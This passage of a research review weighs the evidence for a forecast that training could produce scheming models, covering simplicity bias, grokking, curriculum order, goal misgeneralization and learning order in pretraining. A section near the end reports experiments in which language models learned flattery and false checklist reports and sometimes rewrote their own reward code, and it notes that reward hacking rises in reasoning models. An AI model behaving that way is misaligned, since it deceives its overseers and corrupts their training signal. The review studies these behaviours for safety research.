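The explanation depends on weight decay, but grokking can also happen without it, more slowly and less reliably. Later work has found several causes of the delay. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which fits a linear model with weight decay, and that changing the training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay, and in which the delay also depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, and the number of examples relative to the number of input dimensions. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), nobody has yet unified these explanations.

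Grokking is therefore good evidence that a network can replace a solution that already fits its training data. It is weaker evidence that networks generally end up with the shortest possible program, because the replacement depends on the training settings and small weights are only one kind of simplicity.

### Evidence from random sampling

Hubinger's other main evidence is that gradient descent and random sampling find similar solutions. Random sampling means drawing new random weights until the network fits all its training examples.

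Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on the task of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained a million copies of a network on 10,000 images until each made no training errors, then recorded each copy's answers on 100 new images. Of the about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, the same few tens accounted for 90% of what gradient descent found and 90% of what random sampling would find. For each of these common sets, the probability of gradient descent finding it was usually within a factor of ten of the probability of random sampling finding it. Direct sampling would have taken far too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the random-sampling probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

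Later comparisons are less favourable to Hubinger's assumption. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), actually drew random weights until they fitted up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new examples than networks trained by gradient descent. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a more efficient sampling method to reach 600 examples, with small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. These are their results for the basic network on handwritten digits:

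| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank with more data, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed, but it was still between 5 and 14 points at 600 examples across the three networks and two datasets. Nobody has made this comparison for large language models, so we don't know whether the trend extends to them.

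*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in matrix factorization, random sampling generalises worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than chance. Gradient descent still generalises well in known cases of this kind. But in linear networks with suitably scaled weights, random sampling improves with depth and eventually generalises perfectly. Even in this simple setting, whether the training method matters depends on the network's width and depth.

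Random sampling may not favour the simplest function. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) found that random networks tend towards a particular level of complexity, which depends on the architecture. This level is low for common ReLU networks but could be higher for other architectures.

It is also hard to apply any of these results to scheming. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same if they gave the same answers on the test images. By that standard, an honest model and a schemer that behaves perfectly on every test are the same model. The experiment shows which answers training tends to produce, but not whether an honest or a scheming mechanism produces them.

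### Simpler in the end, but later to appear

Hubinger's argument could be right without making scheming early, because it leaves crude proxies out of the comparison. A proxy is simpler than either a schemer or an honest model, but it fails on some of the training data. Suppose that a world model and search procedure together take 100,000 bits to write down, and consider these invented figures:

| Model | Bits for the complete model | Bits to add once the world model and search procedure exist |
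|---|---|---|
| Crude proxy | 200 | 200 |
| Schemer | 100,020 | 20 |
| Honest model with a pointer | 100,040 | 40 |

A network that starts from random weights and learns simple things first would reach the proxy long before the schemer. If later examples expose the proxy's mistakes, training that favours the simplest complete model that fits would then select the schemer over the honest model. So premise 3 can be true even if scheming is simpler than honesty.

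The last column is more worrying for the forecast. If pretraining has already built the world model and the search procedure, turning the model into a schemer takes less new information than adding an unfamiliar proxy. Premise 3 would then be true of complete models but give the wrong order for fine-tuning. But a short addition may still be slow to learn, because each small step of gradient descent has to improve performance.

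The simpler solution can come later, even in a network with only three weights. Suppose the network's output is *w* + 4*uv* and the correct output is always 1. The network is correct if *w* = 1 and the other weights are 0, or if *u* = *v* = ½ and *w* is 0. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first solution and ½ for the second, so the second is simpler by that measure. But if *w* starts at 0 and the other two start at 0.001, *w* grows much faster, because *u* and *v* each grow at a rate proportional to the other, like the two matrices in a linear network.

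With squared error and a weight decay of 0.001, the output reaches 90% of its target by about *t* = 2.3, with about 1% of the output coming from the *uv* route and the rest from *w*. Weight decay keeps *w* slightly too small, and the remaining error makes *u* and *v* grow. The *uv* route's share of the output rises to about a tenth at *t* = 500, half at about *t* = 1,900, and eventually three-quarters.

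The error stays close to zero throughout this change, so a developer watching the loss would have almost no warning of it. Reducing the weight decay tenfold delays the halfway point to about *t* = 19,000, and removing it prevents the change. In this example, a forecaster who knows which solution is simpler can tell where training is heading, but the timing depends on the starting weights and the strength of the weight decay. A developer who stops training early will not see the simpler solution take over.

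## How the order of training tasks affects the goal a network learns

In the three-weight network, training eventually replaced the early solution with a later one. Researchers can't tell how often this happens by watching ordinary training runs, because whatever a network learns first is usually both simple and common in the data. They can learn more by changing the order of the training tasks or examples. A deliberate order, usually from easy to hard, is called a curriculum. If the same tasks in a different order leave a network with a different goal, then order matters in its own right, which is premise 4.

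### Curricula for animals and for networks

The idea of ordering training tasks comes from animal training. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) traces the first experiment to 1927, when dogs learned a visual task with or without a curriculum. Later studies found that curricula also help rats, pigeons and people. Networks usually benefit much less. They tend to learn examples in a consistent order, so some researchers tried using that order as the curriculum, but it made little difference.

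To find out why, Saglietti and colleagues studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. A "student" network learns to copy the labels that a "teacher" network gives to lists of numbers. Each network has a single layer of weights, and the teacher ignores half of the inputs. These irrelevant inputs are all zero in the easy examples, but in the hard ones they vary as much as the relevant inputs, so the student has to learn to ignore them.

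Easy examples can hide a fault in the student. Suppose it has learned the relevant weights in exactly the right proportions, but also gives some weight to the irrelevant inputs. The formula that Saglietti and colleagues derive for its accuracy then reduces to

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) · arcsin(1/√(1 + Δ*r*))

where Δ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs, and *r* is the total squared weight on the irrelevant inputs divided by the total on the relevant ones. If *r* is 1, the student gets every easy example right (Δ = 0) but only 75% of the hard ones (Δ = 1).

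When the student saw each example only once, starting with the easy ones made it learn faster but improved its final accuracy only modestly. These gains depended on good settings, and with large starting weights the student did better if the hard examples came first. This is probably because easy examples produce no gradient for the irrelevant weights, so those weights stay large until the hard examples arrive.

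The order had no lasting effect when the student trained on each set of examples until it stopped improving. Its loss has a single lowest point for any set of examples, so the student reaches the lowest point for the final set wherever it starts. For the first stage to affect the result, Saglietti and colleagues had to add a penalty proportional to ‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖², the squared distance between the current weights and the weights at the end of the first stage. With this penalty, the curriculum improved the final accuracy. The loss of a deep network has many low points, so early training could affect which one it reaches without any penalty. However, Saglietti and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in other researchers' experiments.

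### Learning a rule before its exceptions

A more recent experiment did find an effect in small nonlinear networks that outlasted the curriculum. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs differed in wings, body pattern and antennae, each of which came in two kinds. A rule based on one feature gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions.

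Each person completed 240 trials, with feedback after each one. For one group, the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first block of trials to half in the last. For another it fell from half to zero, and for a third it stayed at a quarter throughout. Everyone saw each bug equally often, so the groups differed only in the order. The researchers also trained a two-layer network on each person's exact sequence of trials.

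People and networks both tended to learn the rule first. Without a curriculum, the networks passed 60% accuracy on the rule-following bugs after a median of 48 trials, and on the exceptions after 144. All 63 of these networks did worse than chance on the exceptions at some point in the first half of training, as we would expect if they were applying the rule to every bug. The order then affected how many learners went on to master the exceptions as well:

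| Order | People following the rule and its exceptions at test | Networks doing the same |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| No curriculum | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Some of this difference could reflect recent practice, since the networks that saw exceptions late had just seen many of them, while those that saw them early had just seen none. To check, Rubruck and colleagues trained every network on 48 more trials, a quarter of them exceptions. The disadvantage of seeing exceptions early disappeared, and the advantage of seeing them late shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on the exceptions. So part of the effect remains after further training, at least when that training is only a fifth as long as the original.

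The curriculum's effect also depended on what a network had already learned. In a second study, networks first learned a different task that depended on either one feature or a combination of two. The curriculum then improved their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after the one-feature task and 1.8 points after the two-feature task. A study of 1,027 people found a difference in the same direction. When the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer, the curriculum still helped, but the earlier task no longer affected how much. The difference therefore seems to depend on how the first task changes a network's internal representation.

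In these experiments, starting with the simple rule helped learners move beyond it. If a proxy heuristic is like the rule, beginning with tasks it handles perfectly need not make it permanent, provided that later training includes plenty of exceptions. But the same curriculum might also help a model learn to deceive, because a model that behaves honestly except when it can safely mislead the grader is also following a rule with exceptions. Nobody has tested this with the bug task, though, and results from a network with 32 hidden units are weak evidence about a language model.

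### The agent that ran right

Hubinger's example of an agent that learned to go right instead of getting the coin comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for touching the coin. The training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles as well as before, but generally ran on to the end of the level.

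An agent that only runs right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was moved. A script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right reached it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

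The proxy was easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a proxy can sometimes persist despite more contrary evidence. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

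"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that a proxy might be easier to learn than the intended goal because it may depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. In the paper's CoinRun experiment, an agent can make progress to the right at every step, but it reaches the coin only once. The experiment doesn't show which reason applies. It also doesn't establish that the agent learned to run right before it learned anything about coins, because the researchers tested agents after training.

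It is also unclear how far "running right" counts as a goal in the sense that matters for deception. Langosco and colleagues call behaviour goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains it better than a fixed policy with no aim does. A well-trained reflex might meet that definition without representing any outcome. Different parts of the agent also learned different proxies: the part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted future reward responded to a location. Someone who examined only the second part would have misjudged what the agent would do.

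### How rare the revealing levels can be

The 2% result leaves open how rare such levels can become before training stops correcting the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall more than some amount *C* short of the best possible return under the true goal. On all the other levels the paper considers, pursuing the proxy perfectly also earns the best possible return under the true goal.

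Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a proportion α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training is imperfect, so suppose it can stop at any policy within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the policy that follows the proxy. This is the first part of the first theorem. The second part is that when a proportion β of deployment levels are distinguishing, the agent can fall more than β*C* short of the best return there.

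For example, let α be 0.01, ε be 0.02, *C* be 0.5 and β be 1. An agent that follows the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training does not rule out the proxy. A network might still learn the true goal if that were easier.

The proposed remedy replaces the average with regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. In this method, called minimax regret, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimize that worst-case regret. In the example, the adversary would keep presenting distinguishing levels, where the agent's regret is more than 0.5 however rare those levels were originally. The second theorem shows that if training gets within ε of the best possible worst case, the agent's average return is within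 ε of the best on any mixture of levels. This version assumes the agent can see which level it is in, the adversary can find the distinguishing levels, and the reward in those levels is correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training on three grid-world tasks, varying α from 0.001% to 10%:

| Task | Proxy | α at which ordinary training learned the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese, usually in the top left corner | go to the corner | about 10% |
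| Find cheese, usually on a dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Collect keys and use them to open chests | collect more keys than necessary | about 10% |

In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when α was 1%, and some worked at lower values. The most advanced method, which could edit old levels to create new ones and used an exact calculation of the best possible return, learned the true goal in all three tasks at every nonzero α tested. In practice, developers would usually have to estimate the best return, for example from the highest score so far. In the task with keys and chests, the agent rarely scored well by chance on distinguishing levels, so this estimate was too low and understated how badly the agent was doing. With that estimate, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

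Within each task, the experiments varied the proportion of revealing levels but kept the proxy and the network the same, so they isolate the effect of that proportion. But ordinary training needed about ten times as many revealing levels to overcome the corner proxy as to overcome the dish proxy, so something besides their frequency must also matter. One possibility is the relative ease of learning each proxy.

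### Two goals in sequence

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rewarded their agents for the same goal throughout training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead trained agents to pursue one goal and then another. Each agent saw an image of a small random maze and earned a reward for reaching an object, such as a red cross. The 12 objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

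Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red and black objects, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. They trained another 190 agents on sequences that included distractors, objects that gave no reward.

To measure preferences, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either, over 100 episodes. They added a new colour and two new shapes for these tests, giving 24 objects and 276 pairs. They then used three-quarters of each agent's pairs to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. These scores predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, even though nothing in training required consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

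The agents' preferences depended partly on which features were easiest to learn. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained only on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained only on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

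Earlier goals persisted as well. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had been part of its goal for 3 million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also interfered with the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross ended up valuing red more, and crosses much less, than an agent that trained only on the red cross. This is probably because it already approached red objects, so it could earn most of the new reward without learning much about crosses. In some such sequences, the agent's reward didn't drop when the goal changed.

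To predict the preferences from the training history, Brown and Young fitted a much simpler model, which treats the value *v* of an object as the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If that object is the only one in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

*p* = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ)

Simulated training increases *p*, and with it *v*, until *v* reaches a fixed target. The target depends on a constant that allows for imperfect training, and the fitted value puts it at about 1.43. If the new goal's value starts below the target, training adds the missing amount and divides it between the goal's two features in proportion to how readily the network learns each one. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 8.9 for the cross. The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. Leaving that out and starting every value at zero gives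 these results:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

After training on the red diamond, red is already worth 0.80, so the red cross needs only another 0.63 to reach the target, and the cross shape gets two-thirds of that. If the red cross comes first, the cross shape gets two-thirds of the full 1.43. When the two goals share no feature, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, each stage starts from zero, so order makes no difference in this simplified version. The real agents also showed strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

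The full model describes all 298 agents with 57 fitted parameters. It correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. A version given only the last stage of training was right for 77.3% of pairs, and a version given both stages but not their order was right for 87.1%. Brown and Young calculated these figures on the same agents they used to fit the model, but by their main measure of error, the model did almost as well on held-out agents. It also gave useful predictions for two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents.

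So someone who knew everything an agent had trained on, but not the order, would have lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. This is partly because the order could make little difference to many of the agents. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and eight had the same goal twice, leaving only 40 whose goals shared a single feature. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't fully capture the effects of order. They trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one kind of task, and no sequence had more than two stages. A much longer second stage might have erased the first goal.

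This is evidence that what an agent learns first can influence what it values later, in line with premise 4 of the forecast. The effect depends on whether pursuing the earlier goal already earns some of the later reward, so it is not a general tendency for first goals to persist. That condition could well hold for a language model that first learns to please its grader and later trains on harder tasks with the same grader.

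### From flattery to reward tampering

Denison and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this. They trained language models on a curriculum that begins with flattery and ends with an opportunity for the model to change its own reward. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, describe the five tasks and reproduce them with small changes:

1. Answer a question on politics after the user has stated an opinion. Agreeing earns reward.
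2. Rate some bad poems that the user hopes will win a place on a degree course. A high rating earns reward.
3. Report whether a checklist is complete. It isn't, but saying that it is earns reward. A note in the file warns that the user will double-check.
4. Do the same without the note.
5. Report how many rounds of training have taken place. No file contains the answer, but the model can edit the code that calculates its reward.

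The researchers trained the models on only the first four tasks and tested them on the fifth. At each stage, each model made many attempts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ones that earned enough reward before moving on to the next task.

Denison and colleagues found that models sometimes rewrote the reward code in the final task, although they had never been trained to do so. According to a review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in less than 1% of trials. Training the models not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behavior, nor did training them to be harmless. The review describes the result as striking but cautions that such a curriculum may not arise naturally.

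The replication only partly succeeded. McKee-Reid and colleagues ran the curriculum three times on GPT-4o mini, with philosophical questions in place of political ones, and the model never tampered with its reward. They stopped two of the runs after the second task because the model produced fewer than ten successful attempts at the third. In the remaining run it produced 19. After they fine-tuned it on those, it produced 342 successful attempts at the fourth task with a fifteenth of the output budget. This suggests that practice at one deception can carry over to a very similar one, though the fourth task may have been easier because it lacked the warning.

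In another version, McKee-Reid and colleagues showed the model its reward after each failed attempt and asked it to reflect before trying again. They used this method only to collect training examples and tested the model without it. Reward tampering then appeared in two of three runs but was very rare. Their experiments were small, and they warn against drawing conclusions about how developers train commercial models.

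Reflection could also replace much of the curriculum. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini never succeeded at the fourth task in 10,000 single attempts. When it could reflect and try again, it succeeded in 2% of sequences of attempts, and more capable models succeeded in up to 97%. These models found a deceptive strategy without first being trained on flattery. Reflection alone did not lead GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to tamper with the reward code, so the earlier training may have contributed to that final step.

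Newer models also game their tasks without such a curriculum. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested four pairs of open-source models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of reward hacking by 32% to 170%.

The progression from flattery to tampering matches the forecast but does not confirm it, because the researchers chose the order of the tasks. The tasks become harder and more deceptive together, and the model has had the most practice at gaming by the final test. In the replication, honest answers earned too little reward to enter the training data, so the model trained only on examples of gaming. McKee-Reid and colleagues did not try the tasks in reverse or mixed together. If a mixture of the first four tasks produced just as much tampering, the order would not matter and the amount of practice would explain the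 result.

### Separating simple, common and first

A network may learn a proxy goal first because the proxy is simple, because it works on most of the training tasks, or because the experimenter taught it first. To test one of these explanations, an experiment has to vary that factor while holding the other two constant.

Langosco and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of simplicity in another of their mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour and shape had been equally reliable throughout training, and neither had appeared before the other. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that colour was the simpler feature for that network. But Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape, so a forecaster can't assume that colour is simpler in general and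 has to rank the features for the particular network and images.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues isolate the effect of commonness under ordinary training by changing only the proportion of levels that reveal the proxy. Rubruck and colleagues' bug task has the cleanest design for testing order, because every group saw each bug equally often and all the networks then received the same final block. Brown and Young's swapped sequences also match the total amount of training on each goal, but they have no shared final stage, so the second goal might have an advantage just because it was more recent. But crosses usually had less influence when they came second, so recency can't explain that result.

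The same controls would work for the flattery curriculum. Researchers could train copies of one model on the four tasks in the original order, in reverse and mixed together, using the same number of successful examples of each task. They could then give every copy the same final stage before testing it for reward tampering. They could also repeat the experiment with different shares of tasks on which honesty earns more reward, to measure how much that share matters.

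Simplicity would be the hardest factor to isolate in a language model, because models usually attempt more complex deceptions less often, which leaves fewer successful attempts to reinforce. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiments, reflection made successful attempts at some of the deceptive tasks more frequent without making the deception simpler, and reward tampering appeared only in runs that used reflection.

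## What language models learn early and late in pretraining

In the curriculum experiments, researchers chose which task came first, but developers normally shuffle pretraining text. If language models still learn things in a consistent order, that order must come from the network, the text or the task of predicting it. This makes pretraining a good test of premise 2, that the order seen in small networks carries over to language models. The Pythia models from EleutherAI and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI make this test practical because their developers published checkpoints from throughout training.

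### Single words, then pairs, then longer patterns

Of the measures of simplicity described earlier, the order of statistics is the easiest to apply to text. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, first tested it on image classifiers. They edited pictures of one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another. For a single pixel, the edit is

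*T*(*x*) = (σ_B/σ_A) · (*x* − μ_A) + μ_B

where μ is the pixel's average brightness in a class, σ is its spread, A is the picture's real class and B is the target class. If the averages are 0.4 and 0.6 and the spreads are 0.2 and 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.65. The full version edits all the pixels together, so the correlations between pairs of pixels match class B as well.

After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of classifier assigned over 40% of these edited pictures to the target class, compared with 10% for guessing. By the end of training, the share was often below 10%, because the classifiers had learned more complex patterns that the editing had not changed.

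In text, the frequencies of single tokens, pairs of tokens and longer sequences correspond to averages and correlations. Belrose and colleagues used the statistics of Pythia's training data to generate two kinds of nonsense text. They drew each token in the first kind according to its overall frequency, and each token in the second according to how often it follows the previous token. They then measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on both.

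The loss on each kind of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the single-token text. It then rose until about step 1,024, as the models began to predict more structure than the nonsense contained. After that it fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer from the earlier part of a passage what kind of text it was. Pythia's training lasts about 143,000 steps, so the models stopped relying on these statistics alone within the first 1% of training.

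The early part of this sequence was much the same in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and varied very little with the random seed. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the result to runs of up to five words. Across 1,418 checkpoints, the models' predictions most closely matched the frequencies of single words at first, then of pairs, then of longer runs. This held for two training datasets and for two architectures besides the transformer. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced most of the extra Pythia seeds, also found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

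### Removing the complex patterns from a text

Counting becomes impractical for longer word combinations, since most of them occur once or never. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, avoided counting by building models that cannot represent patterns above a chosen order. A pattern of order three depends on three words jointly and can't be reduced to pairs.

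In ordinary attention, the weight one word gives another depends on what the words are. Rende and colleagues made it depend only on their positions, so a single layer adds up separate contributions from the surrounding words and can relate a missing word to only one of them at a time. If a second layer receives the square of this sum, it also gets products of two words' contributions, just as (*a* + *b*)² contains the term 2*ab*, and it can relate the missing word to two others at once. Each further layer doubles the number of words in a product, so *n* layers capture patterns up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1.

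The researchers trained models with two, four and six of these layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Starting from 620 real stories, they repeatedly had a model propose replacements for single words, and accepted or rejected each one according to how well the resulting text fitted the model. After 20 passes, a story from the two-layer model contained the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play".

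Finally, they trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and tested its checkpoints on the altered ones:

| Highest order in the altered stories | When the loss levelled off |
|---|---|
| 3 | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 | still falling at 100,000 steps |

A small model trained to predict the next token learned in the same order across random seeds. On artificial data with patterns of order four, the loss had separate plateaus, much as in a linear network. On real stories, the next-token model's loss fell in a single decline, so a language model can learn in order of complexity without visible plateaus in its loss. The sampling may have left some unintended correlations in the altered stories.

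### Stages and sudden changes

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in training without deciding beforehand what the model should be learning. They tracked degeneracy, the extent to which the weights can change without affecting the loss. Around a minimum, the volume of weight settings with a loss within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and a lower λ means more degeneracy. For a single weight with loss *w*², the settings within ε cover a length of 2ε^½, so λ is ½. For loss *w*⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, λ is ¼.

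They estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters, and divided the run at the points where λ levelled off. They then looked for what had changed in each stage:

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | learns which tokens tend to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | learns common longer phrases and starts using word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | attention to the preceding token strengthens |
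| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form |

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in a fifth stage. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages, though they don't claim that the stages are universal. In the third stage λ fell, so the model became simpler by this measure. Saddle-to-saddle theory doesn't explain this, because in that theory complexity only rises. The method can identify stages only after they have happened.

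Induction heads, the components behind the copying ability described in the first section, are the best case for predicting an ability before it appears. Howe checked whether the component that tracks the preceding token also forms before them in public models. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, it had formed by 1.07 billion tokens, when the models could barely copy. At the next checkpoint, 2.1 billion tokens, all five copied well. Howe then fixed the thresholds and correctly predicted the same order for two generations of OLMo. But the OLMo 2 checkpoints jump from 1 billion tokens, when the model couldn't copy, to 21 billion, when it could, so they confirm the order but don't test a forecast of when copying would appear.

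When induction heads form depends on how developers set up the training run. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), smaller batches make them form after more steps but fewer tokens. Howe says this work provides a formula that predicts the timing from the batch size, the length of the passages and the statistics of the text. So for this one ability, researchers can forecast its place in the learning order and, in controlled settings, the approximate step at which it appears.

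Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how BERT learns grammar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This happened in all three seeds, but they trained only one model size.

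To test whether the first change was necessary for the second, they added a penalty that stopped the heads from forming these links, and the jump in grammatical ability disappeared. But applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a while, apparently because it gave a competing strategy time to develop. So a structure learned early can be necessary for one ability while holding back another.

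Chen and colleagues located each change after the run. They defined it as the step *t* with the largest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where *f* is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. This finds the sharpest upward bend in the curve, but it needs a measurement from the future. If Δ is 5,000, nobody can identify the bend until 5,000 steps later, which is half the length of the whole period in which BERT acquired its grammar.

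### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked performance on 91 tasks through the first trillion tokens of training in Pythia, OLMo and two other models. They counted a skill as learned when a model reached 80% accuracy. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and, near the end, multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

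This consistency depends on how one defines when a skill is learned. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the orders agreed much less. A weak model can reach half of a very low best score early without being good at the task.

Many of the tasks combined two others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three. A model can evidently pass a test of a combined skill before it passes tests of the parts, so a list of prerequisites gives only a probable order, even for tasks as simple as these.

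Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of a combined task, without testing the checkpoints on it, from the curves of tasks that the model represents similarly. For most models, the average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points. But to find the combined task's representation, they needed prompts that the model already answered correctly. The method can therefore reconstruct when a skill appeared, but it can't predict a skill that no model has yet acquired.

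### Dating the abilities that scheming needs

A schemer has to model what its trainers believe. Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children can model other people's beliefs. In one story used for language models, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The model has to predict where David will look for the wine. In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move it.

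Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 192 such passages to OLMo 2 checkpoints. The model with 7 billion parameters passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but took at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief stories. Even then, its performance was erratic. The results at the end of pretraining also varied greatly with the wording of the last sentence, which was either "David goes to get the wine from the" or "David thinks the wine is in the":

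| Parameters | False belief, "goes" | True belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 77% | 29% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 100% | 56% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 90% | 94% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 75% | 98% | 35% |

A model that ignored David's beliefs and always named the wine's real location would score 0% on false beliefs and 100% on true ones. The 7-billion-parameter model almost does this when the sentence says "goes". When it says "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model usually picks the old location, whether or not David saw the wine being moved. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate "thinks" with being wrong, because people tend to use the word when someone's belief differs from the facts. Only the largest model does well on both true and false beliefs, and only with "goes". A forecaster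 who tested only false beliefs with "thinks" would therefore have concluded too soon that the 13-billion-parameter model could track beliefs.

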